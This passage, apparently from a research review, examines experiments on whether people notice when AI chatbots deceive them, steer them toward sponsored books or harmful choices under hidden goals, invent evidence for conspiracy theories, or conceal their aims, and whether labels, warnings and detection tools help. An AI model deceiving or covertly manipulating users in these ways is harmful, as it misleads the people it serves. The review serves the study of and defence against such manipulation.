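Claude was more effective than human persuaders, both when deceiving and when telling the truth. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, the quiz takers' d-prime was about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with humans. Both are far higher than in the festival game, because quiz takers could draw on what they knew about the questions. Their bias toward accepting the persuader's answer (c) differed more, at 0.55 with Claude and 0.33 with humans.

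These rough calculations from averages suggest that Claude misled more people mainly because people were more willing to believe it, whether it was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues think this may be because Claude wrote with more conviction, which fits Maynard's concern about confident-sounding machines. Claude's influence weakened over repeated interactions, while that of human persuaders did not, so quiz takers may have grown more wary of Claude.

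### Explanations that do not follow

A machine can also give reasons for a false claim, and a careful reader might notice that the reasons are bad. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 people, who rated the truth of 20 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and they could change their answer. Some people saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Some labels were wrong, and any explanations given with them defended the wrong answer.

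A wrong verdict from an AI, given without an explanation, raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points. Most of the effect therefore came from the verdict itself, which gave people no argument to evaluate.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations often confirmed what people already thought, leaving less to change.

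Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the conclusion would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation supporting them was invalid. Danry and colleagues take this as a sign that some people noticed the missing logical connection, and recommend teaching people to recognize invalid arguments.

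The evidence that people noticed bad logic is weak. If they had, invalid arguments against true headlines should also have lowered belief less than valid ones did. The estimated effect went slightly in the other direction, though it was not statistically significant. The experiment also used only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines. The headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe to begin with.

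### Doubting the numbers and changing one's mind

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified eight deceptive strategies in arguments by language models, including false statistics, misuse of experts' authority and emotional manipulation. They then had 602 people read short arguments by Claude Sonnet 4 on ten topics on which many people have no firm opinion, such as lab-grown meat and space tourism. Most participants saw arguments that used one of the strategies, while a control group saw only factual arguments.

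Two of the eight strategies changed opinions more than the factual arguments did, but only when the argument opposed the reader's initial view. One was to invent or selectively present facts. The other was to exploit uncertainty by challenging opponents to prove a claim wrong, often a claim about the distant future. The other six had no clear advantage over the factual arguments, but a deceiver can choose the strategies that work.

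The researchers also asked ten people to think aloud while reading. One found a statistic "too absurdly high" but thought the argument was plausible without it. Another doubted the figures in an argument for banning sales of gasoline cars, yet moved from strong opposition to a neutral position. Both recognized that a statement might be false but still shifted toward the argument's conclusion. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but their responses are another reason not to use opinion change to measure whether readers notice false statements.

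Yeo and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about a topic, or who did better on a test of resisting an intuitive wrong answer, changed their views less when they read an opposing argument. Danry and colleagues found that people who did better on the same kind of test were no better protected, and that people who considered themselves knowledgeable believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. Both studies had people estimate their own knowledge, but Yeo and colleagues asked before people read the argument, while Danry and colleagues asked after the AI had given its verdict, when a confident explanation might already have made people feel well informed. Asking beforehand is probably the better way to measure what people already knew.

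### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In these experiments the machine gave a single verdict or a short text. A chatbot that can answer objections might be more persuasive, or might make its deception easier to detect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a revised version of the study mentioned earlier, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the study's first three experiments as false.

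In the first experiment, researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. When it argued against, belief fell by 12.1. The difference in size could easily be chance, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. In the second experiment, standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, produced similar results. One participant's confidence that the government controls behavior by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49% to 99% after they talked to the model.

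Participants also tended to prefer the model that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. They found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite ranking for all four experiments combined, but it conflicts with the paper's summary and looks like an error.

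The ratings may reflect what participants already believed rather than admiration for deception. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model arguing for the theory encouraged a belief they already half held, while the other model contradicted it. Their ratings of bias come closer to measuring detection, and these differed by only 0.05 standard deviations between the two models. But both models argued for one side throughout, so participants could reasonably have considered them equally biased even if they suspected one of lying.

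A fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards, again with permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Average change in belief | Supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. Among the three models that mostly complied, the one that made the fewest false claims was the most persuasive. People may have resisted some of the falsehoods, but three models are too few to tell, and they differed in many ways besides honesty. Even a model whose supporting claims were nearly 90% false raised belief considerably.

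### Where people did better

Large shifts in belief were more often toward the truth than away from it, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Misleading arguments more often produced small changes. Apparently, many people were willing to grant that a theory had some merit, but fewer were willing to embrace it.

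The harm was also reversible. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false or invented information, and a second AI then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. However, participants did not have to detect the deception themselves, because the researchers told them about it. The correction also came immediately, before they could repeat the theory to anyone or build other beliefs on it.

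People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would post in its favor by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant. Participants may have kept some doubts that their belief ratings did not reveal, or worried about looking foolish.

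People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether toward a conspiracy theory or away from it. Less trusting people resisted false arguments better, but they also resisted accurate ones. Frequent AI users were also harder to persuade.

### Misleading with true statements

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. This reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, but left the effect of arguing against one about the same. In roughly 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, the model did not, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than before.

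The model still persuaded some people, even though only 5.9% of its supporting claims were false. The earlier versions of GPT-4o hadn't depended on constant lying either. In the most accurate quarter of their conversations, arguing for the theory raised belief by about 11 points, not much less than average. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A model can select suggestive facts, omit the context that would explain them, and place them together so that they seem connected.

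Checking every claim would therefore reveal little, as with the bookseller's assistant. But unlike the bookseller's customer, participants in this experiment could at least see which conclusion the model was steering them toward.

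## Noticing a hidden agenda in a helpful assistant

Players in the detective game knew that one of the two chatbots was guilty. Online shoppers usually get no such hint, and neither did most of the 2,012 Americans whom Salvi and colleagues asked to choose a book. The researchers waited until participants had chosen before asking whether anything had seemed biased.

### Five ways to promote a book

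All the participants regularly read ebooks, and three quarters used AI assistants at least a few times a week. Each browsed a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive after the study. Because of a logistical problem, the researchers later had to pay participants the price of the book instead, but nobody knew this during the experiments. One in five of the books each person saw was secretly sponsored. The researchers chose these at random, so sponsored books suited the participants no better than the others, and someone picking blindly would choose one about 20% of the time.

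Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The rest told a chatbot what they wanted. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It searched the catalog five books at a time, and one of the five was sponsored. In the mildest version, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In another, it had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book.

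Those three conditions made up the first experiment, in January 2026. A second experiment in February added two variations on the persuasive chatbot. One had further instructions to hide what it was doing. With the other, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the sponsored books carried a label.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Detection score |
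|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |
| Persuasive chatbot, labeled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference on its own. The gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could easily be due to chance, and people reported bias about equally often with either one. Instructions to persuade made a very large difference, with no significant variation among the five models.

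Of the people who used the persuasive chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and only 22.3% reported any bias, so at least 38.9% chose a sponsored book without reporting bias. Some of them would have picked the same book anyway.

### Noticing and identifying

The detection score in the last column reflects both noticing bias and identifying the sponsored books. After the task, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favored, and their score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Those who reported no bias scored zero.

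The average score is therefore roughly the share of participants who noticed something multiplied by their accuracy. For the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% times 80.1% gives 17.9%. Salvi and colleagues describe this as fewer than one in five people identifying the promoted products. That is close, but 17.9% is an average score rather than a share of participants, and it doesn't account for sponsored books that a participant failed to name.

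The low scores come mainly from people who reported no bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting, which suggests the signs were fairly clear to anyone who looked for them. Levine's truth-default theory would predict this pattern.

The people who noticed the bias may have been more observant than the others, or their chatbot may have been pushier. Salvi and colleagues asked only those who reported bias to name the favored books, so nobody knows how well the others would have done. A better test would ask everyone to guess. If people who had reported no bias could still pick out the sponsored books much more often than chance, they must have registered that the chatbot treated those books differently without drawing any conclusion from it.

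### How many reports were false alarms

No one tried to persuade participants in the search condition, yet 11.7% reported bias, compared with 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot. If 11.7% is the false-alarm rate, shoppers had a d-prime of 0.43 for the persuasive chatbot. Using the neutral chatbot's 10.7% instead gives 0.48.

The search engine did favor sponsored books, so the search figure can include correct reports of bias as well as false alarms. A participant who reported bias after noticing that odd titles kept appearing at the top was correct. If many of the 11.7% were correct for this reason, the true false-alarm rate is lower and people were better at noticing than the calculation suggests.

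Most of them probably had not spotted the sponsored books. They named the favored books correctly 24.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People who had used the neutral chatbot did somewhat better, at 37.6%, so a few of them may have spotted the placement. Both figures come from fewer than 50 people. A clean comparison would need a chatbot with no sponsored books, which the experiments did not include.

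A d-prime of 0.43 is higher than the 0.23 for judging human lies, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The response bias differs much more. The same two rates give a c of about 0.98, compared with 0.17 for lie judgments, so the shoppers were far more reluctant to say that anything was wrong. If the shoppers had kept the same sensitivity but had the lie judges' milder bias, about 52% of them would have reported steering, and so would about 35% of the people who used the search engine.

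These shoppers mostly didn't consider whether the assistant was biased, so they don't seem to have been especially poor at telling a biased assistant from an unbiased one.

### What there was to notice

The persuasive chatbot described sponsored books very differently from the others. Salvi and colleagues had three language models classify the sales techniques in each description, after checking the models' classifications against those of two human researchers. Exaggerated praise was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books. Their descriptions were also 67 words longer on average, and the chatbot was much more likely to connect sponsored books to the participant's tastes. Outright false claims in favor of sponsored books were rare, only 3 percentage points more common than for other books.

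The chatbots gave the other books more caveats and warnings, by 55 points, and more flat, minimal descriptions, by 42. These were the two techniques most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book. The chatbots determined how heavily to use each technique in each conversation, so the association does not prove that criticizing the alternatives led people to choose the sponsored book. It is plausible, though, and it would help explain why so few people noticed. A shopper watching for a sales pitch will probably pay attention to the book being praised, while a warning that another novel starts slowly sounds like honest advice.

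Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up books on the web, which kept participants from comparing the chatbot's account with independent reviews. Real customers can read such reviews, though many won't do so before buying a novel.

### Hiding the intent

Chatbots told to conceal their aim were more restrained. They still praised sponsored books and cautioned against others, but they almost stopped giving the alternatives flat descriptions and used personal appeals about half as often. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than those of other books, down from 67.

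When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, only 14.6% of participants reported bias, which was not reliably different from the rates for search and for the neutral chatbot. Salvi and colleagues conclude that concealment makes persuasion nearly invisible. Concealment also made the persuasion weaker. Compared with the neutral chatbot, open persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points and reports of bias by 11.7, while concealed persuasion raised them by 13.8 and 4.0. In both cases there was very roughly one extra report of bias for every three extra sponsored choices.

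The chatbots therefore seem to have become less noticeable mainly by persuading less. This conclusion is rough because the 4-point difference is uncertain and may be zero. The trade-off would still matter to a dishonest seller, who might accept fewer sales per customer in exchange for fewer complaints. Salvi and colleagues tested only one set of concealment instructions, and a company that refined its instructions over millions of conversations might find a better balance between concealment and persuasion.

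### When the assistant admits it

Participants in the labeled condition reported bias most often, but 60% of them still reported none, even though the researchers had warned them and marked the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the product and did not apply it to what the chatbot was saying. The chatbot used almost the same techniques as before, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

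The wording of the question may also have affected the result. A participant who has read that the shop will promote certain books, and then sees it do so, might not call this bias. The 39.9% may therefore understate how many people recognized the promotion.

The label and warning lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 4, so the label and warning may still be moderately useful. However, they did not cancel the persuasion, because people who were given them still chose sponsored books about twice as often as those who used the neutral chatbot.

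### How people felt about it afterward

Participants who used the persuasive chatbot rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5, the same as the rating for the neutral chatbot and higher than the 3.85 for search. They were also just as confident that the book suited them. A company that looked only at customer satisfaction would find no sign that its assistant had been steering people.

Before leaving, everyone could trade their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of people in each condition kept the book, with no significant differences among conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, since people who did not really want their book should have readily traded it. "Conviction" seems too strong. The steered shoppers apparently liked their books as much as the others did, but most people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book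 that cost $7.40 on average.

The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the trade again. Of the 404 people who had used the persuasive chatbot, 26 gave up their book and five took theirs back. The share keeping a book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions but hardly changed in the search condition. The sponsorship bothered people, but few changed their decision because of it. The drop was just as large among those who had seen the labels, which supports the idea that they had not fully taken them in, although people may simply have disliked hearing that the study was about manipulation.

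### Advice that would do harm

None of the novels was a bad choice, so a shopper who followed the chatbot lost little. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested advice that would leave people worse off. They gave 233 participants imaginary situations, each with one sensible option and three harmful ones. Some participants dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication. Their harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget and one with a low initial price but an expensive subscription. Others dealt with personal problems, such as a conflict with a friend, and their harmful options included withdrawing and blaming themselves.

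Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. Some talked to a version that acted as a neutral adviser. Others talked to a version with a hidden goal. It earned 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the sensible one. A third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

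| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
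| Personal problems: mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The figures for harmful switches come from the paper's results section. The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 62.3% for the hidden goal and 35.8% for the neutral adviser.

More than a quarter of the people with a neutral adviser also switched to a harmful purchase, so manipulation did not cause every bad choice. The hidden goal roughly doubled the rate for purchases and more than tripled it for personal problems.

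Sabour and colleagues conclude from the helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because someone can find an adviser useful while suspecting it of favoring certain options, as people often do with salespeople. The mentions of ulterior motives are more informative, because the researchers had asked only for general impressions, and anyone who brought up a hidden motive had thought of it unprompted. Others may have had the same suspicion without writing it down, so these percentages are a minimum.

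For purchases, nobody with a neutral adviser mentioned an ulterior motive. Unprompted suspicion therefore seems to be better evidence of manipulation than a "yes" to the direct question in the book experiment, where more than a tenth of people reported bias even without persuasion. However, each percentage is based on about 40 people, so 28.9% is only about 11 people.

Adding tactics did not lead to more harmful choices, but more people mentioned an ulterior motive and fewer found the assistant helpful. With groups of this size, the difference in mentions between the two manipulative versions could be due to chance, though it fits the book experiments, in which the more insistent chatbot was also more noticeable. The version with tactics relied mostly on pleasantness and charm, and used guilt in only about 2% of its replies about purchases and 5% of those about personal problems.

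When the topic was a personal problem, people with a manipulative adviser mentioned ulterior motives hardly more often than people with a neutral one. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the influence was more covert in these conversations. People may also have found it harder to imagine a motive. It is easy to guess why an assistant might recommend an expensive fitness tracker, but harder to think of why it would want someone to blame themselves for a quarrel. If so, people look for hidden agendas using what they know about selling, which helps them much less when the goal is not commercial.

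### Everyday questions

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discussed ordinary questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data. They chose a topic and rated related statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

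Some participants talked to an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging overwork or unnecessary spending. Others talked to one with a benevolent hidden aim, such as encouraging rest or thrift, and the rest talked to a neutral assistant. The researchers told the assistants with hidden aims not to let users realize they had an agenda. Participants' beliefs moved about 10 points toward the harmful aims, compared with an average of 1.4 points with the neutral assistants. Harmful aims moved beliefs more than benevolent ones did. Giving the assistant a profile of the user's personality and values made no significant difference.

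Shen and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the assistant's intentions and how manipulative they found it, but the first version of the paper does not report the answers. It therefore shows that a hidden aim changed what people believed, but not whether those who changed their minds had suspected anything.

Shen and colleagues tested whether visible signs of manipulation in the conversations predicted how far people's beliefs moved. They had GPT-4o score the conversations using four published methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to belief change, and the correlation was just 0.14. Even someone who could recognize every flattering phrase and false deadline might therefore misjudge how much an assistant had influenced them.

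People can sometimes sense manipulation without being able to identify it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) adapted the same kind of assistant while developing a tool that flags manipulative tactics. In a first trial with 12 people, participants often said that the manipulation was obvious without the tool. One said they felt pushed but didn't know how. However, a notice after the assistant's third reply had told participants that it might be manipulative. Smith and colleagues made the assistant subtler before the main experiment.

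### Google DeepMind's tests

The largest experiments of this kind come from Google's AI laboratory. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants discussed a topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone, which is close to the bookseller's assistant's situation.

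A comparison group turned over cards with information on the same topic that was also one-sided, so any difference between the groups reflects what conversation adds to a biased selection of facts. Afterward, participants stated their opinion again and could act on it, in one case by committing money.

The model changed people's beliefs and behavior, though how much varied by topic and country. Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative techniques in the conversations, and found that using more of them did not consistently make the model more successful. This agrees with what Shen and colleagues found when they scored the language of their conversations.

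Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive" rather than "manipulative", because a participant may have changed their mind for good reasons that came up in the conversation. The same caution applies to the other experiments. A change of mind also doesn't show whether the participant had guessed that the model had a goal.

### Machine or salesperson

These results fit Maynard's description of a fluent, agreeable machine that gives people no reason to suspect it, but the experiments did not test it. None included a human adviser with the same hidden goal, so they cannot show whether people would have missed a human bookseller's agenda just as often.

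The closest comparison is between the search engine and the neutral chatbot, which both put sponsored books first. People reported bias at nearly the same rate with each (10.7% against 11.7%), though they should have reported less with the chatbot if conversation alone made them less alert. However, there was little to notice in either version, so the comparison would be more useful if both had included the same slanted descriptions.

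### Low stakes and trusted researchers

Even if all these figures are accurate, they may not reveal a weakness in human judgment. People in a university study have good reason to believe that nobody there is trying to cheat them, and these participants also had little to lose. The shoppers were choosing a free book that most of them would exchange for a dollar, and Sabour's participants were making decisions for an imaginary person. Sperber and colleagues would expect little vigilance under these conditions.

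The objection is strongest against the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. The products had no names or brands, so participants could not look them up or use what they already knew about them. Someone spending their own money on weight-loss medication would surely ask more questions about a product with hardly any reviews. But the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions to protect them, and some of those people might have been easier to manipulate.

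This objection has less force against the book experiments. Choosing a novel is a low-stakes decision in real life too, so participants were probably about as unsuspicious as they are when shopping. They also weren't unusually trusting of researchers. Salvi and colleagues had recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, which should if anything have made them more alert.

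The labeled condition also helps separate trust and low stakes as explanations. The researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, so trust in the researchers was no longer a reason to assume it was neutral. More than half still chose a sponsored book. Low stakes remain a good explanation, because a person who wants a pleasant novel and doesn't care who profits has no reason to resist the promotion.

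Higher stakes may well improve detection. The paid quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues were much better at telling good advice from bad, but they also knew something about the questions, so it is unclear how much the money helped. The DeepMind studies suggest that people can still be influenced when they have to commit some money, but they don't show whether people became more suspicious.

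Outside the laboratory, people may also be slower to suspect an assistant that has given them good advice every day for a year. A test of the same steering under different brand names would be more informative if participants spent their own money on something expensive and one of the brands was an assistant they already used.

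## Whether disclosure, warnings and practice help

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. People may want to know this for its own sake, but the disclosure protects them from manipulation only if it makes them harder to mislead.

### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

Knowing that they are talking to an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's view. Those who believed they were talking to an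 AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

Tomaino, who studies marketing at the University of Florida, attributes this to people's beliefs about machines. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing with it. But people who don't argue back lose the protection of testing what they have heard.

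Other experiments have found no such effect. In the study mentioned earlier from PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, a language model weakened false beliefs whether or not people knew it was a machine. The topics may explain the difference. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model arguing against conspiracy theories reduced belief by only 3.8 points out of 100 when researchers told it to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments, compared with 13.8 points when it could use evidence but had to be brief. When a conversation depends on evidence, it may matter little who presents it. There is less evidence about the best time to exercise, so the outcome may depend more on how strongly the listener resists.

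Labels on written messages also seem to do little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance, and almost exactly as much with the AI label as with none. All three groups also judged the message equally accurate and were equally willing to share it. Only older people responded somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

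The researchers had corrected any factual errors in these messages, so the experiment could show whether a label makes people more suspicious in general, but not whether it helps them tell misleading messages from sound ones.

Labeling a chatbot as AI did not detectably change how much it persuaded people in a live conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults in the week before the European rule took effect. Each participant chatted with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent one. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the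 label gave them almost no new information.

### Distrusting the source and believing the message

In some earlier studies, labels seemed to reduce persuasion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. But in another study it covers, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, yet thought no worse of the advice and were just as willing to use it.

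The clearest case comes from *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), in which 403 Americans debated a chatbot about government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Half read that a Chinese company had developed the chatbot, and half that an American company had. Both groups talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their stated views.

Before the conversation, participants trusted the supposedly Chinese chatbot's goodwill and integrity less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though they considered it just as capable. This lower trust in a rival country's chatbot did not make them harder to persuade. Both groups moved toward the chatbot's position by similar amounts, with agreement rising on average from 25 to 36 points out of 100, and participants did not argue more with the Chinese chatbot.

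People can distrust a speaker and still believe what it says, because they can judge the argument itself. If the bookseller's assistant describes a novel about lighthouse keepers, a customer who distrusts the shop may still like the sound of the story. Distrust should matter more when a claim rests on the speaker's word, such as a statistic the listener cannot check. Timing may matter too, because people mostly think about the subject during a conversation and turn their attention to the source when a survey asks about trust.

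### Revealing the aim

A third group in the British experiment saw the AI label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to conceal its goal. This group's support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Its members also reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

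This fits Friestad and Wright's account of how people cope with selling, in which recognizing a tactic changes what the words mean to them. Participants already knew they were talking to a machine, but many had not known what it was trying to do. The result is more encouraging than the small effect of "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment. Quoted instructions leave people less to infer than a label does, and people may care more about a campaign influencing their politics than about a publisher selling them a novel.

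It is less clear that participants judged the chatbot's arguments better. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the opinion change that the disclosure prevented may have been reasonable. The experiment had no impartial chatbot for comparison.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, show that suspicion can make an honest chatbot less persuasive. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with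 a politician from that party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning. Those who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued harder, as the British participants did, but here they were resisting a chatbot that was trying to correct them. Afterwards, they also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less and were less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions.

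Warnings may reduce persuasion by prompting people to argue back, although neither experiment proves this. Both warnings attributed a motive to the chatbot, while the Chinese label left people to imagine one. People can argue against true claims as well as false ones, and suspicion made both a chatbot with a concealed goal and a truthful one less persuasive. Together, the results look more like a change in response bias than a gain in sensitivity. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same warning to people talking to honest and dishonest versions of one chatbot.

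In an experiment on simple AI labels, more than 400 people judged true and false social media posts about science, according to the news site The Debrief. Labeling posts as AI-generated sometimes made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. A label with that effect would reduce sensitivity by making true and false posts seem closer in credibility.

### Flagging manipulation as it happens

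DISARM, a tool developed by Smith and colleagues, is designed to show people which replies to doubt during a chat, which a warning given beforehand cannot do. It shows a general notice after the chatbot's third reply and adds tags under suspect replies naming the kind of pressure involved, such as emotional or social. A user who clicks on a reply sees the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic works and what hidden incentive it may serve.

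In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on everyday matters. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Beliefs moved toward that aim by 15.3 points out of 100 among people without the tool and 3.3 points among people with it, a 78% reduction. Users of the tool also rated the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0, and considered its advice more biased.

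Users of the tool seldom confronted the chatbot, however. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, about 40% simply continued the conversation, 28% disputed the chatbot's claims, and only 4.6% challenged its motives. People who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further toward its aim, though they may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

Every participant had a manipulative chatbot, so every general warning was justified. Someone who stopped believing anything after the first warning would have done as well as someone who weighed each reply. To measure sensitivity, the researchers would have needed to include an honest chatbot and have the tool sometimes flag it by mistake.

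The tool also read the chatbot's tactic directly, since the chatbot chose one before writing each reply, so it did not have to identify the tactic from the text. When Smith and colleagues tried to do that, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's answers hardly matched theirs. The 78% reduction is therefore closer to what a nearly perfect detector might achieve than to what a company could offer its customers now.

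After the researchers revealed the hidden aim, participants with and without the tool also trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used the tool. Some of this distrust may be sensible, but people will also apply it to assistants that deserve their trust.

### Warnings that are sometimes wrong

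*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that had to identify manipulation from the conversation itself. Participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten points, the researchers had the chatbot use a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user or warmly describing a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. A separate language model checked each exchange. When it flagged possible manipulation, an animated dog on the screen barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the participant to reconsider.

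The 150 participants were split evenly among five groups. Some could dismiss the dog's warnings, while others had to write a reply before continuing. Two groups instead received a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these also practiced writing a manipulative message. Everyone could flag messages they considered manipulative.

| Help received | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages flagged |
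|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning, dismissible | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

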